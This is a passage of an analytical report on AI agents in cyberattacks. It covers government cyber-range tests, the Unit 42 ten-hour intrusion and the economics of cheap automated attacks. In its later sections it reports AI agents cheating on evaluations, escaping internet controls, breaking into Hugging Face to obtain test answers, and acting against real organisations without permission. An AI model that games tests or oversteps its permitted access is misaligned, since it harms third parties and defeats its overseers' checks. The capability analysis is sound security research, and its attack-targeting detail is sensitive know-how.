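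It is also unclear how much of the attack chain the system covered. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believed AI had run the attack from end to end, with no human in the loop. But he quotes Google as saying only that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which takes an attack as far as the break-in. The stolen data on the server shows that the operators' intrusions went further, but not whether an agent or a person took the data.

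Google rates the overall threat more cautiously than its slogan suggests. Mancini's *Google* (2026), an article in The Hill, reports that the company puts the threat at "Stage 5" of its scale, where AI carries out several parts of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. The rating covers attackers in general, so it can be accurate even if exploit_agent needed less supervision.

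Google's "first" is best read as the first case that Google itself has seen. Riley (2026) points out in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's previous quarterly report, two months earlier, had found no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. But that same September, Anthropic described GTG-50020's agents, which found and exploited flaws without supervision. The attack on 1,200 websites had also begun before Google published its November findings.

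The agents chose the individual actions, but even if exploit_agent broke into sites entirely by itself, people had already made several important choices. They had selected the models, had to supply the access keys, and had decided that the system should attack without asking for approval. They had also decided which kind of software to watch, so a person probably set at least the general range of targets. The concentration on French websites suggests that someone had narrowed the targets further, though it could be a side effect of the software those sites use. The press accounts don't explain how the operators meant to profit, and the use of the stolen data is unknown.

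The builders had also picked a task that needs relatively little judgement. A security update limits the code an attacker has to examine, so Google thinks exploiting known flaws may be a more efficient use of AI than searching for unknown ones. It is also fairly clear whether a break-in has worked, although some AI-written attacks still fail. But unlike the Morris Worm's author, exploit_agent's builders left the agents to work out how to exploit each new flaw.

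Google expects such operations to need less human involvement as the models and tools improve. Approval is probably the easiest decision to hand over to an agent, because an attacker who trusts the agent's results can stop checking them. But even if an agent can find thousands of vulnerable organisations, a spy who wants drone designs or a criminal who wants a ransom still has a reason to decide which ones are worth attacking.

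## What controlled tests show about complete attack sequences

An agent that acts without human approval has nobody to correct its mistakes. Reports of real attacks rarely show how much difference this makes, since investigators may never see the attempts an agent gave up on. Controlled tests are better for measuring this because researchers can give an agent the same goal on the same network several times and count how often it completes the attack.

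### Why errors add up

Suppose an attack on the kitchen company takes 20 steps, and an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and any failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. An agent can therefore seem reliable on single tasks and still fail most long ones.

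This simple model allows only one try at each step. In practice, an agent can try another password when a login page rejects the first, as long as it notices the rejection. The table shows the chance of completing 20 steps if the agent gets one more try after each failure it notices, with the same odds as before.

| Success rate per step | Never notices a failure | Notices half its failures | Notices every failure |
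|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

An agent with a 95% success rate that notices every failure is more likely to finish than a 99% agent that notices none.

Retries don't fix every error. An agent that lacks the skill for a step will probably fail it again, and one that mistakes a failure for a success, as Claude sometimes did in GTG-1002, has no reason to retry.

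### The judgement in early 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that fully autonomous attacks were still limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people (quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). Researchers had seen agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of an operation and fail to recover from simple errors until a person stepped in. Retries do little to help such an agent, because it often can't tell what went wrong or where it was in the operation. At the time, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk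 review*.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had similar results. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two of these ranges. One, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The other simulates an industrial control system and takes seven steps.

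No model finished either range. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged 1.7 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. The best single attempt reached step 22. On the industrial range, even the most recent models averaged fewer than two steps.

Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Part of the gain probably comes from agents having room to try something else after a failure. An attacker needs no extra skill to raise the limit, so a test with a low limit can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

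### The first complete runs

The judgement that agents couldn't manage long sequences was soon outdated for the best models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, as described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Other models followed, and AISI built harder ranges. The table lists complete runs, in which the model reached the final goal without human help.

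| Range | Model | Reported | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
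| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and any failure ended the run, an agent would need a success rate of about 96% per step to complete three runs in ten, and about 98% to complete six in ten. These figures illustrate how a small gain in reliability could double the number of complete attacks, but they aren't measurements of the models, because real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry.

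With only ten attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, since a model that fails one time in five would still complete 12 runs in a row about 7% of the time. But the change since February is much too large to be due to chance.

AISI also has a set of shorter, self-contained security tasks, and it timed human experts on many of them. It uses the set to estimate the longest task, in expert time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the leading models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the set could hardly measure them. Only six of its tasks would take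 an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but CAISI (2026) found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, as Anthropic does, but Moonshot can't do this when people run Kimi K3 on their own machines.

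Average scores don't show why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a stall could mean the model lacked the security skill for one difficult step, or that it couldn't keep following a long plan. A better tool might make up for the missing skill, but not for the difficulty with long plans.

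### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a fairly easy target because AISI planted a route through it and the agent starts with access to the network. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April.

The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate areas for office staff, management and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems, and they received no instructions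 on how to do it.

Both of OpenAI's Astra models succeeded in every run that finished; an unrelated fault cut short one run by GPT-6 Astra. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, describes agents that got stuck on simple errors until a person helped.

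GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some news coverage compared that run with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody timed human attackers on the same network.

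AISI also made the test easier than planned by misconfiguring a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the external machines. The models still had no passwords, but they effectively started as an intruder with a foothold would. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

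The models also ran with their safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. An ordinary customer who asked the released model to attack a company should face refusals and monitoring that were absent from the test. Zero Energy wasn't meant to measure how well those protections work against a determined attacker.

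AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### Tests outside AISI's ranges

Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. One part used ten long scenarios that required planning, adaptation and recovery from failed steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten at least once.

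Irregular also tested the model on 226 challenges involving current, real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of them but none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A network can follow many good practices and still be easier to attack than a single well-protected device, which may explain GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy, a network that AISI also calls hardened. AISI had to turn off some of Windows's built-in protection there because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

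Other researchers have used real computer systems. For example, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gave agents and professionals the same penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, on an organisation's live network. ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built, performed well against the professionals and cost far less. The researchers caution that there were too few participants for a proper statistical comparison. The participants also had at most ten hours of active work, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The short limit may have favoured agents, which can search many systems quickly, over people who needed time to learn how the network worked.

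Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called Zealot to attack a cloud environment, meaning computing and storage that an organisation rents from a provider. A supervisor agent chose among three specialist agents, for infrastructure, web applications and cloud services, based on what the attack had achieved so far. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* reports that Unit 42 wanted to test such abilities directly after Anthropic's disclosure of GTG-1002.

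From a single general instruction, Zealot found a way in, obtained credentials, gave itself further permissions and copied data out of a database. It went from first access to the sensitive data in two or three minutes, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. The target was an isolated test environment with existing configuration mistakes for the agents to find, and a person occasionally had to intervene, according to daily.dev's *Can AI Attack the Cloud?* The test is good evidence that agents can link these stages very quickly when the weaknesses are there, but weaker evidence that they can do so unaided.

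AISI had a similar result on a system it hadn't built as a test, a staging copy of its own research platform. Its staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real problems. Because staff directed the search, this shows that models can find weaknesses in a working organisation's systems, but not that they can attack them without human direction.

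### What test networks lack

None of AISI's published ranges had a security team trying to stop the agent. Zero Energy's automated protection could block some actions, but nobody investigated an alert, disconnected a machine or changed a stolen password. The study of professional penetration testers used a real network, but the organisation's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

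Defenders matter because they can end an attack after a failed step. In The Last Ones, an agent loses only time and tokens when it does something that would normally set off an alarm. If each failed try instead had a one-in-five chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, an agent with a 95% success rate per step and unlimited retries would complete 20 steps about 81% of the time. Without the defender, it would almost always finish. If every failure alerted the defender, the agent could never retry, and the figure would drop to 36%.

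Successful steps can also expose an attack. A scan may give the agent what it needs while alerting the kitchen company's IT staff that someone is looking around. When Irregular tested evasion, the ability to avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The same two models differed greatly on the long scenarios, so an agent's ability to complete an attack may improve faster than its ability to hide one.

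Test networks also lack unpredictable users. On a real network, the accounts employee might change her password halfway through an attack, switch off the computer the agent is using or call IT about a strange message. She might also open the agent's phishing email. Zero Energy had no real users to disrupt an attack or give the agent a way in.

Real companies also tend to have larger, messier networks, with old systems that nobody has cleaned up and cloud-based identity services. An agent has more to search there, but also more neglected machines to find. The tests lack these features, and it is unclear whether that makes them too easy or too hard.

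How much reliability an attacker needs depends on the consequences of failure. A model that completes three runs in ten would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time. That may be enough for a criminal who can choose among many poorly defended companies. A spy targeting one particular organisation may not get five attempts, because the first failure can warn the defenders.

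Agents can also score well by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers therefore need to check how an agent reached the goal as well as whether it did. In one case that month, an agent's attempt to cheat turned into a real intrusion.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

While OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model, its agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to a technical report OpenAI later published, they then broke into parts of its own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) reports that the agent targeted Hugging Face because it had correctly worked out that the company held the answers to the test.

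The Hugging Face incident is evidence of capability, not criminal misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. It also answers the objection that cyber ranges use targets designed for the test, since Hugging Face's systems were not. But a single incident gives no success rate, and the conditions were unusual. The agents ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products and had ample time and money for a task that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as impossible. Their activity was also noticed, and OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

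A week after OpenAI took responsibility, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters off had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

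## How agents shorten an attack

The length of an attack depends on several intervals, and an agent affects some much more than others. *Working time* is the time an attacker spends on a stage, such as searching the kitchen company's server for customer records. *Waiting time* is the time between stages when nothing happens. An intruder might find a password on Friday evening and not try it until Monday. The third interval begins before the intrusion, when a software maker publishes a fix for a flaw. Attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was, then attack customers who haven't installed it.

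An agent can shorten working time by reading and typing quickly and running several sub-agents at once. It can shorten waiting time by working at night and starting the next step as soon as it has a result. It can also help an attacker turn a published fix into a working attack.

### Why the whole attack speeds up less than the agent's part

Suppose an operation takes 100 hours, and an agent can do 80 hours of that work 20 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 4, but the other 20 remain, so the operation takes 24 hours. It would take 5 hours if the agent could do all the work 20 times faster.

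Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of the operation's time that an agent can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster the agent does that part, the whole operation becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the example, it becomes about 4.2 times faster.

| Share of the 100 hours the agent can speed up | Total if the agent is 20 times faster | Total if the agent takes no time at all |
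|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5 hours | 50 hours |
| 80% | 24 hours | 20 hours |
| 95% | 9.75 hours | 5 hours |
| 99% | 5.95 hours | 1 hour |

An attacker who already uses an agent for 80% of the work therefore gains little from a faster one. Even an agent that finished its work instantly would save only 4 more hours, while raising the agent's share of the work to 95% would save about 14.

Human approval can still slow an attack. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign worked office hours, so an agent that needed approval in the evening might have had to wait until morning. An attacker can remove this delay by letting the agent continue without approval, at the risk of more mistakes.

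Other delays depend on the victim. A phishing email achieves nothing until the accounts employee opens it, and a phone call lasts as long as it takes to persuade her. Ransom negotiations are slow because the company's managers have to decide whether to pay, probably after talking to lawyers and an insurer. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sherrod DeGrippo, a vice president at Unit 42, says criminals already use AI in these negotiations. That may speed up the criminals' replies, but it doesn't make the managers decide sooner. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 gave his victims 48 to 72 hours, which is longer than some intrusions take from start to finish.

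### Breakout time and dwell time

Breakout time is the time from an attacker's first access to lateral movement. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout in criminal intrusions took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

Some intruders never need to spread to other machines, so they have no breakout time. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that tricks employees over the phone into giving up their work accounts. In one case, the group was stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account, because the account already gave access to the online services that held the data.

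For such cases, the time from first access to exfiltration is a more useful measure. CSO Online's *Cyber attacks enabled by basic failings, Palo Alto analysis finds* (2026) covers 750 incidents that Unit 42 investigated. The fastest attackers began taking data 72 minutes after first access, compared with nearly five hours in an earlier year. These figures cover only the fastest attacks, so they don't show how long a typical one takes.

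Dwell time is the time from first access to discovery. In Mandiant's investigations, its median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, according to Kutscher, even as the breakout times reported by CrowdStrike fell. Both can happen because dwell time also depends on how well defenders are watching and on what the attacker wants. Spies usually try to stay hidden, and their median dwell time was 122 days. Dwell time was about nine days when organisations discovered an intrusion themselves and 25 days when somebody outside told them, according to Help Net Security.

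Dwell time is therefore a poor measure of how fast an attacker works. If an agent steals the kitchen company's records overnight and nobody notices for two weeks, the dwell time is two weeks. If the criminal emails a ransom demand the next morning, the dwell time is less than a day, even though the agent worked just as fast.

### The ten-hour intrusion

The best-known figures for the time agents can save come from Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published in September 2026. An attacker used agents to break into a company's network and reach its most sensitive systems in less than 10 hours, then demanded a ransom. Unit 42 counted more than 50 ATT&CK techniques in the attack and estimated that people would have needed around two weeks.

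The attacker got in through a web service the company had exposed to the internet. An agent mapped the internal systems, and sub-agents searched the company's source code for passwords and access tokens. Some of these tokens opened the system where the company stored its other credentials, which gave the attacker administrative control.

Next, the attacker misused the company's automated software build system to steal the keys to its cloud accounts. With those keys, the attacker could use the company's own AI services to continue the operation at the company's expense. The agents also set up several separate ways back into the network. They failed to plant hidden access in the files that define the company's cloud systems, because the company had restricted who could change those files.

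At the attacker's direction, an agent also left behind an 80-page report on the victim's security, with dozens of the weaknesses it had exploited.

Unit 42 found little new in the attacker's techniques, which required no new zero-day or exceptional skill. The time savings came largely from agents that read each tool's output and quickly chose the next step. The agents passed findings to each other in structured text files, much as Claude used notes to carry information between phases in GTG-1002.

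A person still set the objectives and made the important decisions. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who called the attack a human-directed intrusion in which AI handled delegated tactical work.

### What the two-week estimate rests on

Unit 42 could reconstruct the ten hours from traces on the victim's systems. The two weeks is an estimate of how long a human team would have taken, and Unit 42 doesn't explain how it reached that figure. Its investigators have seen many human-run intrusions, so the estimate has some value, but nobody had a team of people attack the same network for comparison. The company also sells services against AI-driven attacks.

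The report compares the attack to a coordinated effort by several red teams, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission, but doesn't give the number of people involved. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, estimated that what appears to be the same attack would have taken humans "at least 10 days", according to CyberScoop. The two estimates may be the same, since two working weeks contain ten working days.

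The size of the speed-up depends on whether "two weeks" means calendar time or working time. Two calendar weeks are 336 hours, so a 10-hour attack would be about 34 times faster. Ten eight-hour working days are 80 hours, which would make it 8 times faster. The difference is evenings, nights and a weekend or two, and an agent working at a human pace can still save that time by working through it.

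Unit 42's ten-hour timeline starts with the break-in, so it doesn't include any time the attacker spent choosing the victim or preparing the agents. It also doesn't include the ransom negotiation.

Part of the account relies on the attacker's claims. During the negotiation, the attacker told Unit 42 that the operation used frontier AI models and agent software built for attacks. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* reports that the attacker also said agents had carried out every stage. The attacker had a reason to exaggerate, because a frightened victim may be more willing to pay a ransom.

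Unit 42 saw requests going to several AI models in parallel, files that agents used to share information, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. These findings make heavy use of AI very likely. They are weaker evidence that agents carried out every stage, since a person could have stepped in without leaving an obvious trace. Unit 42's table names only six of the more than 50 techniques, so outsiders can't check that count.

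Unit 42 also corrected the report a day after publication, changing "ransomware attack" to "ransom attack". Cornelißen (2026) found the change by comparing the two versions in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*. The attacker had demanded money but had not encrypted the victim's files. The correction matters for the comparison because encrypting a large company's systems would have been an additional stage that took more time.

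The security company Sygnia made a similar estimate in July. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a lone attacker with AI agents completed in 72 hours what would otherwise have taken weeks. Two companies have reached the same conclusion from different cases, but both compared a real attack with a hypothetical one carried out without AI agents.

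### From a published fix to an attack

Google measures how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after the software's maker releases a fix. Help Net Security reports that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative average means that, on average, exploitation began before the fix was released.

This average doesn't show that companies usually have no chance to update, because it mixes zero-days with flaws that attackers exploit only after the fix. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its fix and two others 4 and 5 days after theirs, the average is −7 days, even though defenders had some time to install two of the three fixes.

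A proof of concept is code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. For flaws with a published proof of concept, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten this interval, but says the pattern "predates the widespread integration of frontier AI into vulnerability research". One reason for the pattern is that attackers have much less work to do once the code is published.

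Early activity isn't always malicious. In April 2026, a researcher published code for exploiting CopyFail, a flaw in the Linux operating system. About 94% of the related events that CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours involved people testing the code. But just over 20 hours after publication, CrowdStrike found a Belarus-linked group using it against a Ukrainian government body.

Attackers can also benefit from flaws that defenders' AI finds. An AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within the week. This case isn't evidence that the attackers used AI themselves.

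An exploit written quickly may also not work. On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most didn't work and AI had probably written them. A count of new exploits would therefore greatly exaggerate the threat. Still, an attacker needs only one that works, and a system such as exploit_agent can try its own code on real targets.

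### Exploited zero-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines flaws from January 2025 to August 2026. The table uses the figures that Markovic reports from it.

| Flaws that attackers exploited | 2025 (12 months) | January to August 2026 (8 months) |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Flaws that Google rates as high risk | 28 | 75 |
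| Zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |

August was much worse than the average. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in that month alone, as Otto reports from its November update.

If zero-days occurred independently at an average rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. But they aren't independent, because attackers may exploit several flaws together, as they did with two in Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025. One month is also a short period, and Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its zero-day counts can change as investigators discover past incidents. The yearly totals haven't risen steadily either. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) gives 90 for 2025, down from an earlier record of 100.

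Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that already had a fix. Subtracting the zero-days from the totals leaves about three already-fixed flaws exploited per month in 2025 and six or seven per month in 2026. This group more than doubled, while zero-days rose by a little under 40%. This rough calculation assumes that Google counts both groups the same way.

AI analysis of fixes, as in exploit_agent, may explain part of this growth, though Google presents that only as a possibility. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, as monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. They exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. More disclosures can help attackers even without AI, because companies have more fixes to install and may take longer to reach the important ones.

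### How much of the speed comes from AI

Attacks were getting faster before agents could carry them out. Palo Alto Networks' *The Ransomware Speed Crisis* reports that the average time to data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2023. Google's figure for the average time to exploitation fell by 64 days between 2018 and 2024, and by only six more in 2025. Criminals had also nearly eliminated the wait when one group hands over to another, largely without AI.

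The causes of the faster breakouts in 2025 are less clear. CrowdStrike links them to AI and reports that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89%. But it doesn't publish separate breakout times for attacks with and without AI, which would be needed to measure AI's effect. Mandiant didn't consider AI the direct cause of breaches that year. Stolen passwords are another plausible explanation, because an intruder who logs in as an employee can skip several stages.

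Ten hours is slow compared with the fastest of these intrusions. The phone-phishing group started stealing data in less than five minutes, but it used only one account and the services that account gave access to. The attacker in Unit 42's case worked through source code, stored credentials, the software-building system and cloud accounts. Agents probably help most in broad intrusions like this one, where a person would have to read a lot of unfamiliar material and make many small decisions. An agent can save much less time in a quick theft from a single account.

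Records of individual commands allow a more direct comparison of how fast agents and people work. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes a set of campaigns in which agents carried out intrusions with standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every 10.5 seconds on average. When a person was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the figures suggest that the agent issued commands only two or three times as fast as a person.

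The agent was active for 140 minutes over two days. If those were full days, it was inactive about 95% of the time, and an agent twice as fast would have saved at most 70 minutes.

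## What an attack costs and which targets become worthwhile

A slow attack can still make money if it costs almost nothing to run. If an agent takes two days to break into the kitchen company, the attacker doesn't need an employee to work on it for those two days and can use other agents to attack other companies at the same time. Low costs can therefore change which organisations criminals attack, as well as how quickly they attack.

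An attacker's fixed costs, such as building the scaffolding or developing an exploit, stay the same however many targets he attacks. The marginal cost is what he pays to try one more target. It is mostly labour when people do the work by hand and mostly computing when an agent does it.

### When an attempt pays

Suppose *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is the value of what the attacker takes, *m* is the cost of turning it into usable money, and *c* is the cost of trying. On average, an attempt pays when

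*p*(*V* − *m*) > *c*

The attacker pays *c* every time but *m* only after a success.

Suppose the kitchen company's records are worth $2,000 to a criminal, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and selling the records costs nothing. The criminal takes in an average of $20 per attempt. If a person does the work at $500 per attempt, the criminal loses $480 on average. If an agent cuts the cost to $5, he gains $15. But if selling the records costs $1,600, a success leaves him only $400. His average takings fall to $4 per attempt, so he loses an average of $1 even when an attempt costs $5.

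By the same condition, an attempt is worthwhile when the takings are at least *m* + *c*/*p*. The table shows this minimum for *m* = 0.

| Cost of an attempt | 0.1% chance of success | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| $50 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| $5 | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |

The table's figures don't include the cost of turning a successful attack into money. If that cost is $1,600, a victim worth less than $1,600 is unprofitable even when the attempt itself is free.

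Fixed costs determine how many attempts an attacker needs to break even. If he spends $30,000 building his system and gains an average of $15 per attempt, he needs 2,000 attempts. If he can find only 200 suitable companies, he would lose most of his investment, even if each attempt costs little.

### Why costly attacks needed valuable victims

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this kind of reasoning in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to become victims each year. Close to two billion people were online at the time, many of them without basic precautions. Herley attributed the low share of victims to the difference between scalable and targeted attacks.

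The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of people attacked. Once a criminal has the equipment, sending ten million phishing emails costs little more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's work. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people. He therefore needs victims of above-average value and a way to identify them. Wealth is very concentrated (fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, according to Herley), so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone.

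Dinei Florêncio and Herley extended the argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). A method that works on one person can still lose money when an attacker uses it on everyone. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

Choosing victims is also difficult because an attacker can't see in advance who will be profitable. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, describes targets that are attacked but yield nothing as false positives. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, works out how much information an attacker needs to avoid them. If one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he has to find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets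 as among the rest.

An agent makes it easier to choose targets because it lowers the success rate an attacker needs to break even. If a success brings in $2,000 and an attempt costs $500, one attempt in four has to succeed. When only one target in 10,000 is worthwhile, the feature he selects by must then be more than 3,000 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. If an agent cuts the cost to $5 per attempt, one success in 400 is enough, and the feature need only be about 25 times as common. An outdated server might be a good enough sign at $5 but not at $500. The attacker still has to choose, though, because attacking companies at random would bring in an average of 20 cents per $5 attempt.

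The need for scale also protected unpopular software. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) noted that attacking an application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. So criminals concentrated on popular products and treated all their victims alike. Carlini and colleagues argued that language models would let attackers tailor attacks to each victim while still reaching many. In May 2025, they considered some of these attacks too expensive for wide use, but expected that to change as models became cheaper.

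### What agents cost in tests

Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular gave three AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten challenges based on real security flaws. Their paper *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that the models solved nine. Each success cost less than $1 on six of these and between $1 and $10 on the other three, including the cost of failed runs. On those three, the models succeeded in 30 to 60% of runs, at about $2 a run.

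In those challenges, the researchers gave the agent one website and told it the site contained a flaw. They also tested a setup closer to what a real attacker faces, giving agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges and letting them decide where to look. Each success in this setup cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, and the agents no longer found all nine flaws. They jumped from one part of the domain to another without following up promising leads.

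Even so, a success cost no more than about $10. The larger uncertainty comes from costs that Wiz Research and Irregular didn't count, including building an agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to supervise it. Each challenge contained a hidden code that proved the agent had succeeded. The researchers found that without such a signal, agents exaggerate minor findings and have trouble telling useful access from noise. An attacker would therefore have to pay someone to sort the results or build software to do it.

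Cheap attempts also achieve nothing if the agent keeps looking in the wrong place. In a real incident Wiz investigated, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and never found how the intruder had got in. A person who started with a broader search found the entry point in about five minutes.

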